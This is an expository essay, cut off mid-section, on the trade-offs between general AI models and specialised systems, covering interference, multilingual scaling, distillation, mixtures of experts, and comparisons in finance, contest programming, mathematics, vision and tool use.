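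Suppose a network has only two parameters, law's gradient is (2, 1), radiology's is (2, −1), and each training step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from the parameters. A step on law alone lowers the error in law by about 0.01 × (2² + 1²), or 0.05. A joint step uses the sum of the two gradients and lowers it by about 0.01 × (5 + 3), or 0.08. The 3 is the dot product of the gradients, 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1). It is positive when the two fields push the parameters in broadly the same direction, perhaps because both need English grammar. If radiology's gradient is (−4, 1) instead, the dot product is −7. The joint step then lowers the error in radiology, which has the larger gradient, by about 0.10 but raises the error in law by about 0.02.

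A joint step also processes twice as many examples as a step on law alone. A specialist could use the same compute for two steps in law and lower its error by about 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the joint step. So even when transfer occurs, the specialist can still be ahead in law for the same training compute, although the generalist has also learned some radiology.

Limited capacity is another source of interference. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* with two made-up phone books, each pairing 80,000 random names with 22-digit numbers. Together, the numbers in the two books hold about 11.7 million bits of information, and the network had 12.9 million parameters. The researchers trained the network on both books for a while, then made two copies and trained one copy on each book.

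If the books were identical, more joint training was always better. If they shared only half their entries, or none, and training time was short, accuracy was highest when joint training took 20 to 40 percent of the budget. With more joint training than that, accuracy fell because one network could not memorise both books accurately. Some joint training helped even when the books shared no entries, presumably because looking up a name is the same skill in both.

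Forgetting happens when developers train a network on one task after another. Nothing in the later training protects the earlier ability, so the new updates can overwrite it. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) measured this in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. On tasks outside the specialists' fields, the model scored 5.4 points lower after fine-tuning on answers from specialists of its own size, and 14.8 points lower when the specialists had 8 billion parameters.

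As with the *E. coli* populations, a lost ability doesn't prove a trade-off. A network may lose an old skill only because its training no longer includes that skill, so an experimenter has to train for both skills at once to test for a trade-off.

### Adding languages

Researchers have studied transfer and interference most thoroughly with human languages. In 2019, Alexis Conneau and colleagues described the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages to a model of limited capacity can make it worse at each of them. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in *ATLAS*, using 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. As the number of languages grew, multilingual models did worse relative to a single-language model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, though the penalty was smaller in larger models.

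They summarise the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and training data:

loss = L∞ + A·K^0.11 / N^α + B·K^(−0.04) / D^β.

Here K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. The other letters are fitted constants. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity. Its exponent on K is positive, so the term grows as languages are added, by about 29 percent for ten times as many. The third term is the loss due to limited data. Its exponent on K is slightly negative, so each language needs somewhat less text of its own when the model also learns others.

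According to this law, the penalty for generality shrinks with scale but doesn't reach zero in any finite model. A larger N makes the whole capacity term smaller, and the penalty for extra languages stays the same fraction of that term at every size.

The law also shows how the answer depends on the budget. Longpre and colleagues calculate that for one model to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, it needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training tokens, or about 3.8 times the compute. Four separate models of the original size, each covering a quarter of the languages, would together need four times the parameters and four times the compute. The single model therefore takes slightly less compute to train and about a third of the storage, but it needs 40 percent more computation for each answer.

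Longpre and colleagues calculated a transfer score for pairs of languages. They first trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of one language, then estimated how many tokens a model trained half on that language and half on another would need to predict the first language equally well. If it needs 84 billion, the score is 0, because the second language neither helped nor hurt. If it needs 63 billion, the score is 0.5. The bilingual model would predict the first language better than the monolingual model after the same number of training tokens only if the score were above 1.

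Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. The average transfer score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs. Similarity predicted transfer here, unlike in the *E. coli* experiment. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it lost the most efficiency from multilingual training.

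A specialist's advantage also depends on having enough text. Developers of a Swahili model soon have to reuse the same text, and the model learns less from each repetition. Eventually, spending extra compute on Swahili may do less good than spending it on text in another language. Generality is therefore most likely to help in fields with little data, where a specialist can't make full use of its compute budget.

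Longpre and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a multilingual model with training from scratch as ways to build a specialist in one language. For models with 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning was better below about 144 billion training tokens, and training from scratch was better above about 283 billion. Between these figures, the better method depended on the language. The comparison leaves out the compute used to build the multilingual model, which is reasonable for a developer who can download one. The compute needed for training from scratch to become the better method grew with model size to the power 1.65, so doubling the number of parameters roughly tripled it. As models grow, fine-tuning a general model should therefore more often be the best way to build a specialist with the compute a developer has.

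### Text, images and speech

Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues reported in 2023 that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text together outperformed comparable models trained on only one of them. This happened even though speech, like images, differs from text more than one language differs from another, and so might interfere more. They modelled competition between kinds of data as depending on model size and the amount of data, so the effect of mixing them can change from harmful to helpful.

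*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) offers a less direct comparison for text and images. It started from one model that handles both and built five specialists, for scientific reasoning, general questions about images, reading documents, finding items on a computer screen, and understanding physical surroundings. Each was the best in its own field and worse than others elsewhere. However, the document and screen specialists, which had first trained on several fields, were the strongest overall. This suggests that broad training gave them a useful start, but the specialists' training also differed in other ways. Because all five were the same size, the comparison can't show how the performance lost by combining text and images changes with scale.

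### One model or sixteen

Seto and colleagues applied the method of the phone-book experiment to ordinary web text. They sorted the text into 16 domains by meaning and trained a model on all of them. They then made 16 copies, continued training each on one domain, and used a router to send each question to the right copy. The shared stage used D tokens and each copy used D′ more, for a total of D + 16D′. They compared this system with one model of the same size trained on the full mixture for the same total number of tokens.

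With 1.3 billion parameters and about 720 billion tokens, the best plan was to use 340 billion tokens for shared training and about 24 billion for each copy. At 2.7 billion parameters, the same compute covered about 350 billion tokens, of which 220 billion went to shared training. At both sizes, the split models scored 1.5 to 2 percent better than the single model on a set of question-answering benchmarks. In a separate test on five specialised kinds of text, including legal and medical documents, the split 1.3-billion-parameter models had about 9 percent lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

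This disadvantage of generality persists when the training budget and cost per answer are fixed, but not when the number of parameters is fixed, because sixteen copies of the smaller model have about 21 billion parameters in total. A customer who kept only two of the copies in memory for each task lost some of the benefit.

At 1.3 billion parameters, training sixteen specialists separately from scratch worked much worse than training a single model on everything. Each specialist had only a sixteenth of the compute and had to learn English on its own. But at 125 million parameters, fully separate models did well. Seto and colleagues explain that models this small had already trained on more text than they could make good use of.

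The amount of shared training needed before splitting helps also rose with model size, so a larger network can keep learning from the mixture for longer. But part of their evidence about scale depends on an assumption, because they chose a scaling law in which the penalty for training on the mixture fades as the model grows. After they fitted the law to smaller models, it predicted the loss of 2.7-billion-parameter models well. This supports the assumption over that range, but leading general models are hundreds of times larger.

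Even a 2 percent difference could be expensive to close, because a model that has already seen a lot of text improves very slowly with further training. The researchers estimate that a single model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the split models at the largest budgets.

### Learning from one child's surroundings

At the other extreme, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained 144 models, each with about 17 million parameters, on only 100,000 words per model. The words came from recordings of speech in the homes of 16 children.

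Every child's models predicted speech from that child's surroundings better than speech from the others'. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, or about 1.7 times the probability for each word. But about 95 percent of the advantage came from the roughly 6 percent of test words, such as names and household terms, that were missing from the training text of models trained on other children. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words produced much the same pattern of similarities between households.

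When Feng and Frank kept the total at 100,000 words but drew them from more children, the models became better at predicting speech from all the households together. Going from one child to 18 improved prediction by roughly 0.36 bits per word. The models' scores on a grammar test showed no clear trend. So the specialists seem to have learned the common grammar about as well as the generalists did, and the specialists' advantage came from local vocabulary.

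This experiment fixes the number of training words, so a generalist is necessarily trained on fewer words about each household. An AI model for a single company should have a similar advantage over rivals whose training data lacks the company's product names and abbreviations. Making the rivals larger would not supply those words. Feng and Frank used one model size for these comparisons, so the results don't show whether increasing model size would reduce the rest of the gap.

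### Combining specialists after training

After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, leading developers now often train specialist models and then combine them. The later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Training one skill at this point can damage another, which developers call a "see-saw".

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one solution in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). From a single pretrained model, it trained separate specialists for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks (which take many steps and use software tools), agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then generated training data for one general model. That model performed "only marginally below" the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. In this last stage,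 DeepSeek trained the model on reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences together, because training on them one after another risked making it forget earlier skills.

That is good evidence that a single network can hold all these skills, but it doesn't show that breadth has no downside. After the comparison in which the general model trailed the specialists, it received extra training and they did not. DeepSeek also built an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, by training only on reasoning data and penalising long answers less. The company reports that this variant surpassed GPT-5, while the general version was comparable to GPT-5. Some of the improvement may come from longer answers, which cost more to generate.

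By 2026 many developers had adopted multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model generates its own answer, and the specialist model in that subject supplies the probability it would have given to each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used this method in place of the mixed stage of reinforcement learning, to train one student from more than ten specialists.

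*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lets readers compare a combined model directly with its teachers. The table shows the seven benchmarks on which the best teacher was a separately trained model.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
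| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The student slightly exceeded its teacher on five of the seven benchmarks, but on web search it gained only about a third of the teacher's advantage. On five other benchmarks, the student served as its own teacher to preserve what it could already do. There it improved by 4.1 points on difficult prompts but lost 3.9 on creative writing. The average loss is close to zero, but some fields have large losses, and a specialist needs only one such field to find a niche.

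The loss in performance was more uniform in a smaller model. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from several specialists of the same size. With each of the four methods tested, it reached about 95 to 98 percent of their performance in their own fields. This comes close to measuring how much performance a model loses by being general at a fixed number of parameters, though the student and the specialists did not have equal training budgets.

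When the teachers had 8 billion parameters, the student could learn more from them but could also lose more performance outside their fields. In one set of tasks, the student reached 99.3 percent of the teachers' performance in their own fields by imitating their answers, but lost 14.8 points elsewhere. With on-policy distillation, it reached 73.3 percent and lost 3.3 points elsewhere.

Some interference comes from the training method rather than a limit of the network. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) examined student models that learned from specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions. These students did no better than one taught only by the best single specialist, and they gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as the feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates, like the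 larger gradient in the two-parameter example. Giving it less weight improved the result without adding parameters.

Choosing the right teacher for each question doesn't prevent interference either. According to *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher also influences the student's abilities outside the teacher's field. As one specialist's share of training increases, the student's scores move towards that specialist's on every benchmark, including those where the specialist is weak. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) deals with a related problem by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for subjects that no specialist covers.

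Developers need these methods because skills do not combine easily. But in nearly all of this work, developers aim to sell one general model, and the specialists are a temporary stage in building it. A company that owns all the specialists can merge them before customers have to choose between them.

### Thinking and quick answers

A conflict between two modes of answering led Alibaba's Qwen team to divide a product. In early 2025, the team tried to combine in one model a "thinking" mode, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and an "instruct" mode, which answers at once. The team abandoned the attempt in July 2025. VentureBeat quotes its announcement that it would train the two separately "so we can get the best quality possible".

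*From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay by a member of the team, explains that developers reward an instruct model for being brief, direct and fast, but a thinking model for using more tokens and exploring alternatives. Unless the training data was very carefully selected, the combined model was mediocre at both. Its reasoning became bloated and indecisive, and its quick answers became less reliable and more expensive. Many customers also wanted only cheap, quick answers for large batches of routine work.

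The conflict is between ways of answering, so it can arise even within a single subject such as law. It seems avoidable, though, because a model that can identify which behaviour a request calls for doesn't have to compromise between them. As the essay notes, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3.1 offered both modes in one model. DeepSeek-V4 has three levels of reasoning effort. DeepSeek trained specialists with different limits on answer length, then combined them into one model that marks the mode in the format of its response.

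### Experts inside one model

A mixture of experts builds specialisation into the network. Many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result to the next layer, where another router chooses.

The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. In each of its 61 layers, a token uses one shared expert, which is active for every token, and 6 of the 384 others. The 6 can be chosen in about 4.3 trillion ways per layer. The shared expert can do work that every input needs, while the others reduce interference because an update for one token leaves most of them unchanged.

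The router chooses experts separately for each token, so a single sentence can use many of them, and developers deliberately keep the workload balanced between them. Nobody has to decide in advance what each expert is for, so the word "expert" is misleading if it suggests a professional specialty such as law or radiology. By contrast, the sixteen models of Seto and colleagues are complete networks, each for its own domain, and a question goes to only one of them.

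Experts add capacity without adding much calculation per answer, which should help most with facts. Samy Jelassi and colleagues reported in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) that experts improve memorisation more than reasoning. DeepSeek's two V4 models show a similar difference. The larger model has 5.6 times as many parameters. Before post-training, it scored 55.2 on a test of short factual questions, while the smaller scored 30.1. On a broad test of reasoning, the larger scored 87.5 and the smaller 86.9. The larger model also uses more parameters per token, and the reasoning scores may be near their ceiling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

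*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes the same limit in a smaller model. The model, which has 309 billion parameters, beat a competitor with about a trillion on several tests of reasoning and mathematics, but scored only 20.6 on factual questions against the competitor's 35.3. The developers attribute the low score to the model's limited number of parameters. Breadth therefore does reduce how many facts a small general model can hold about each field, and a specialist of the same size could use its parameters for the facts of its own field.

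### Training for the question at hand

In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue that even today's large models are too small for everything they have to represent. A network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal values. There are many more concepts in the world than dimensions in this space, so the directions overlap. As a result, the last step of the network, which turns internal values into an answer, can't treat every concept correctly at once. In a simplified version of their theory, the error of this step is 1 − d₂/d₁, where d₁ is the number of concepts and d₂ the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875, and it falls to zero only when the two numbers are equal.

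Any one question involves few concepts, so a network can improve on it by temporarily specializing in those. In test-time training, a program finds the training examples most similar to the question, trains the model briefly on them, and then has it answer. This adds no new data, so any improvement must come from using the network differently.

On ImageNet, a standard image test, they retrained only the last step of the network on the 50 training images most similar to the test image. Accuracy rose from 78.3 to 79.4 percent. On handwritten digits it rose from 98.6 to 99.0 percent, which removed about three in ten of the remaining errors. When they applied ten of these temporary specialists to the whole test, accuracy fell to 77.0 percent on ImageNet and 36.4 percent on digits. Gains on some images therefore came with losses on others, as we would expect if capacity is limited.

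The gain shrank as models grew, both in the two image tests and in a test with language models. The researchers could apply the method only to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. In the image tests, the gain also showed a slight tendency to increase with the amount of training data. How much performance a model loses by being general may therefore depend on whether model size grows faster than the amount models have to learn. Under step 3 of the argument, it will. If developers keep adding subjects and languages as fast as they add parameters, the loss could persist.

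However, a remaining performance gap wouldn't necessarily sustain demand for a separate specialist, because the owner of a general model can create a specialist for one question and discard it afterwards if the improvement is worth the extra computation.

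## General models against specialised systems

In controlled experiments, a network usually performs slightly worse on each task when it has to learn many. But a general model on the market may have been trained with a hundred times the compute of its specialised competitor. In finance, programming and mathematics, general models have overtaken many systems built for one field. Specialised systems remain competitive where the data aren't text, where finding a good answer takes an enormous search, or where the answer has to arrive within milliseconds.

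### Finance and medicine

In March 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general model, two weeks earlier, and GPT-4 scored higher on most of the public finance tests that researchers later gave both models. BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10²³ calculations to train (six per parameter for each of its roughly 570 billion tokens), while outside estimates for GPT-4 are around a hundred times higher. Financial text may well have been the better use of each unit of compute, but Bloomberg had much less compute than OpenAI.

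*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) makes a more even comparison, between a general version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and UltraMedical, a copy that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. Both have 8 billion parameters and cost the same to run, but the general model scored higher on both tasks. Given a medical term and five possible definitions, it picked the right one 76.1 percent of the time, against 74.1 percent for UltraMedical, a difference that could be chance. When deciding whether a term in a patient's record was jargon, the general model was right 58.8 percent of the time and UltraMedical 53.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. With 2,990 questions in this second task, the gap is very unlikely to be chance.

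The errors suggest that UltraMedical hadn't lost its vocabulary. On the jargon task, it was wrong in 368 cases where the general model was right, and in 367 of these it had labelled an ordinary word as jargon. The general model nearly always made the opposite error. Keng and Sun then reweighted UltraMedical's internal components, turning down a few that pushed it towards the answer "jargon", and the gap closed. So fine-tuning seems to have made the model too ready to label words as jargon. This is one small model and a narrow part of medicine, but it shows that specialising a model can make it worse in its own specialty.

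Medical imaging is less settled. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) wrote that most systems for medical imaging and self-driving cars used specialised models. They also reported, based on business surveys, that generative AI tools were rapidly replacing specialised systems in jobs such as imaging and fraud detection. Both could be true if the field is moving from specialised to general models.

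### Contest programming

The history is clearer in programming contests, because OpenAI tested three related systems on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1, an early general reasoning model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI tuned for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI); and o3, a later general model. The IOI is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each.

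OpenAI specialised o1-ioi by giving it further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and designing a procedure for using it in the contest. Engineers split each problem into its official subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. They then ran the programs on test inputs, grouped those with identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

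Codeforces is a website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players. The extra training raised the model's rating there from 1673 to 1807, and the full procedure raised it to 2214. Then o3 reached 2724 without any of the hand-designed steps. A gap of 510 points means o3 should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95 percent of the time. On the IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 under the contest's limit of 50 submissions, and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. o3 had learned part of the engineers' procedure through training. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a slow, simple program and compared that program's output with the output of its faster solution.

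The specialist, o1-ioi, generated 10,000 programs per subtask, while o3 generated about 1,000 per problem but had much more training compute. The contest therefore shows how quickly a larger general training run can overtake hand-made specialisation, here in about five months. Specialising still helped, since o1-ioi was far better than plain o1.

NVIDIA has since tried the same thing with newer models. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of the company's general models on worked solutions to contest problems. The solutions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is also a general model. The table gives percentage scores for single attempts on the IOI, a university contest (ICPC) and a benchmark of contest problems.

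| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general (3 billion active parameters) | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, tuned for contests | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, general (55 billion active parameters) | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, tuned for contests | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (the teacher) | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

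Tuning more than doubled the IOI score of the small model, Nano, but raised that of the large model, Ultra, by only 5.2 points. The two models were tuned differently, so this gap doesn't clearly support the weaker version of step 3, which predicts that generality hurts performance less as models get larger. Nano trained three times on 1.2 million solutions and then had reinforcement learning, while Ultra trained once on fewer than half a million. Ultra also had less to learn from a teacher model that scored only about 10 points higher on the IOI and slightly lower on LiveCodeBench Pro. The comparison with GLM 5.2, a general model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is easier to interpret, as GLM 5.2 beat both contest versions on all three tests.

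Search at answer time can matter more than either kind of training. Ficek and colleagues ran each tuned model for five rounds, letting it write up to 200 programs, submit ten different ones and receive the scores before trying again. This raised Nano to 468 points out of 600 on IOI 2025 and Ultra to 502, where gold required 438.3. But a general model can also use this kind of search. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had already reached gold on the same contest with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download.

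At IOI 2026, a version of NVIDIA's Ultra tuned for the competition scored 535.4, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. By October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported all 600 points for OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked through a program that made it solve, review and verify over several sessions. The two systems weren't tested under matched conditions, and NVIDIA's had to keep to the human contestants' limits on time and submissions. Still, general models can reach the newest specialist's score.

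### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a rule-based geometry engine. Together they solved four problems over two to three days and finished one point short of gold.

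A year later, general and specialised systems attempted the same six problems. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reported that both companies' general-purpose reasoning models solved five. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that a specialised prover from the start-up Harmonic also solved five and one from ByteDance solved four, but both took days and needed someone to rewrite the questions in a suitable form. The specialised provers had one advantage: a program can check a formal proof with near certainty, while an expert has to read an informal one.

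By 2026 the contest had become too easy to separate the leading AI systems. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* describes a test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, in which four systems all scored the maximum of 42. Three came from developers of general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Moonshot AI) and one from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. Even if a specialist were well ahead of a general model, these scores would not show it.

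NVIDIA's maths-tuned system did less well, with 30 points against a gold cutoff of 29. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built it from the general version of the Ultra model and two versions with extra training on proofs. The run generated about 2.3 billion tokens and took 4,800 chip-hours on NVIDIA's GB200s. In the team's tests, using a second version solved problems that the first couldn't, whereas doubling the number of attempts by a single version helped little. Slightly different models therefore have slightly different strengths even within olympiad mathematics, and a single owner can combine those strengths by running all the models, as NVIDIA did.

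Mathematical research is a harder test because the answers are not already known. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) traces the main results and the systems behind them.

| Date | Result | System | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Silver level at the IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised |
| July 2025 | Gold level at the IMO | OpenAI's experimental model, Gemini Deep Think | General |
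| July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | General |
| October 2026 | 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems | Internal OpenAI model | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude | General |

The Jacobian conjecture was about when one can undo a map defined by polynomials, and the counterexample disproves it in three or more dimensions. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on both and released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean file of about 17 million lines. Liu describes the model behind October's manuscripts only as internal to OpenAI, so those results are weaker evidence about general models.

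Developers train these general models heavily on mathematics. DeepSeek, for example, trained a separate mathematics specialist and then merged it into its general model. The table shows that developers can bring a model to the forefront of research mathematics without giving up its other uses.

### The program around the model

Most of the recent successes involved a specialised component, but this was often the program around the model, which developers call a harness, rather than the model itself. The harness assembles the model's prompt, runs tools, stores intermediate results and starts further attempts.

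Liu and several collaborators built harnesses for research mathematics. The simplest, Rethlas, alternates between a model that writes a proof and a model that looks for errors in it. GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas found a correct one in 44 minutes. A more elaborate harness, Pharos, imitates a research group with a leader. GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry, the Hartshorne conjecture, even with guidance from an expert. The same model inside Pharos found one in 20 hours with no human help. Liu selected these cases, so they show that a harness can make the difference between failure and success, but not how often it does.

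A harness that wasn't built for mathematics can still improve a model's mathematical results. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) ran five models on the 2026 IMO problems, once in each provider's own coding agent and once in a common harness called AutoFyn. With AutoFyn, GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 2.0. Claude Fable 5 got full marks in both, so its score couldn't rise. Harder problems leave more room for improvement. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, a harness raised the number of problems GPT-5.6 solved from 112 to 251 out of 304 on Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems.

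A harness is much easier to move between models than a skill stored in a network's parameters. AutoFyn worked unchanged with all five models. A company could build a business on a good mathematics harness, but the harness wouldn't give any one general model a niche that the others lack. However, it makes answers slower and more expensive, so a model that didn't need it would have a cost advantage.

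### Chess, proteins, weather and robots

Chess engines outplay general models because of search. An engine examines millions of positions a second, and evaluating each one takes very little arithmetic. A general model that uses 49 billion parameters for each token, like the larger DeepSeek-V4, does about 98 billion calculations per token. A chess engine can examine many thousands of positions with that much computation. More chess training would improve the general model's judgement of a position before any search, but with the same computation per move it would still examine far fewer positions than an engine. A developer could avoid this trade-off between generality and search by routing chess questions to a tiny chess network inside the model, but that would amount to building a chess engine into it.

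With proteins and weather, the obstacle for general models is more the form of the data. Kerry and Mishra point out that, besides Gemini, Google DeepMind has released AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points around the globe. If each number took three tokens to write out, one snapshot would take about 700 million tokens. GraphCast takes in the whole grid directly, with only about 37 million parameters.

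Text models are poorly suited to data on a grid, but that doesn't necessarily mean the skills conflict. Developers once had to add a way for language models to take in images, and they could do the same for weather maps or molecules. A lack of effort may explain much of the gap between general models and specialised systems. Comparatively few customers want a ten-day forecast for the whole atmosphere, and a company that owns both kinds of system has little reason to merge them when one can call the other.

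Robots must also respond within a time limit. An arm that corrects its grip 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction, and a model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce only two tokens in that time. A small controller can easily compute the correction that fast, so usually a large model decides what to pick up and a small one moves the fingers. The specialist is useful here because it is small, and a general model can't be small and also store facts about everything else. I think this is the best case for a lasting trade-off among the four, since using more compute per answer makes responses slower.

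### What general models still see badly

If general models have a weakness that leaves room for a specialist, it may be in simple visual tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into sets of four close variants. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses.

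The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when Kelly and colleagues counted a group of question variants only if the model was consistently right on all of them across repeated tries. Some of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. The more telling result is that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text.

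*HumanSightBench* (2026) breaks vision down into 21 abilities. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, the eight models tested all failed the same 16 percent of the 2,876 items in all three runs. In counting, by far the worst ability, that share was 61.8 percent. After the update, GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 abilities, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in five and a model called Seed-Evolving in two. This is the pattern that step 1 of the argument requires, in which each competitor outperforms the others somewhere. Step 2 concerns whether the pattern can last, which a single ranking can't show. Alibaba's lead in colour perception, for instance, might come from a constraint that forces OpenAI to give up something else to match it, or just from better training pictures.

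The weakness doesn't extend to all visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tests judgements of distance and position in scenes. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects lie within a certain range, people were right 71.3 percent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 85.6 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1, at low reasoning effort, 80.6 percent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. These models have no special module for geometry, so their scores suggest that general training can produce a skill that some engineers had expected to require one.

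Neither Kelly and colleagues nor *HumanSightBench* compared a general model with a specialised vision system, so their results point to an opening for a specialist but don't show that one has filled it. A factory that needs to count bottles on a belt has good reason to prefer a dedicated counter today. But developers of general models can see the opening too, because Kelly and colleagues based their question categories partly on failures that people had shared on social media, and have published about a fifth of the exam.

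### Calling a specialist

A general model that can run a chess engine will play as well as the engine, provided it passes on the position correctly and reports the answer faithfully. A customer who wants a good move can therefore use either one. But this isn't evidence that a single network can combine general ability with specialist chess skill without a trade-off, because the chess skill is still in the engine.

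Tool use also changes who competes with whom. Kerry and Mishra describe generative AI as a front-end layer, with specialised systems behind it doing much of the actual work. In this arrangement, the specialist loses its direct customers to the general model but gains the general model as a customer. The two have stopped competing for the same resource, so the specialist can last even if few people ever open it themselves. However, this does nothing to keep general models distinct from one another. If they can all call the same protein predictor, none of them gets a protein niche out of it. (An owner can refuse access to a rival, but then the niche depends on ownership and not on what the models can do.)

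The general model also has to call the specialised tool at the right times. Suppose the model solves 70 percent of a certain type of problem on its own and the tool solves 95 percent. If the model calls the tool nine times out of ten, it will solve 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70, or 92.5 percent. If it calls the tool only half the time, it will solve 82.5 percent, and a customer with difficult problems would do better to use the tool directly.

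*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of choice can reduce performance. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, takes tasks from seven existing tests of search, programming, reasoning and tool use. The same ten models were tested in two settings. In the domain-specific setting, each model had only the tools for the task at hand. In the general setting, it had the tools for all the domains and had to work out from the request which ones it needed.

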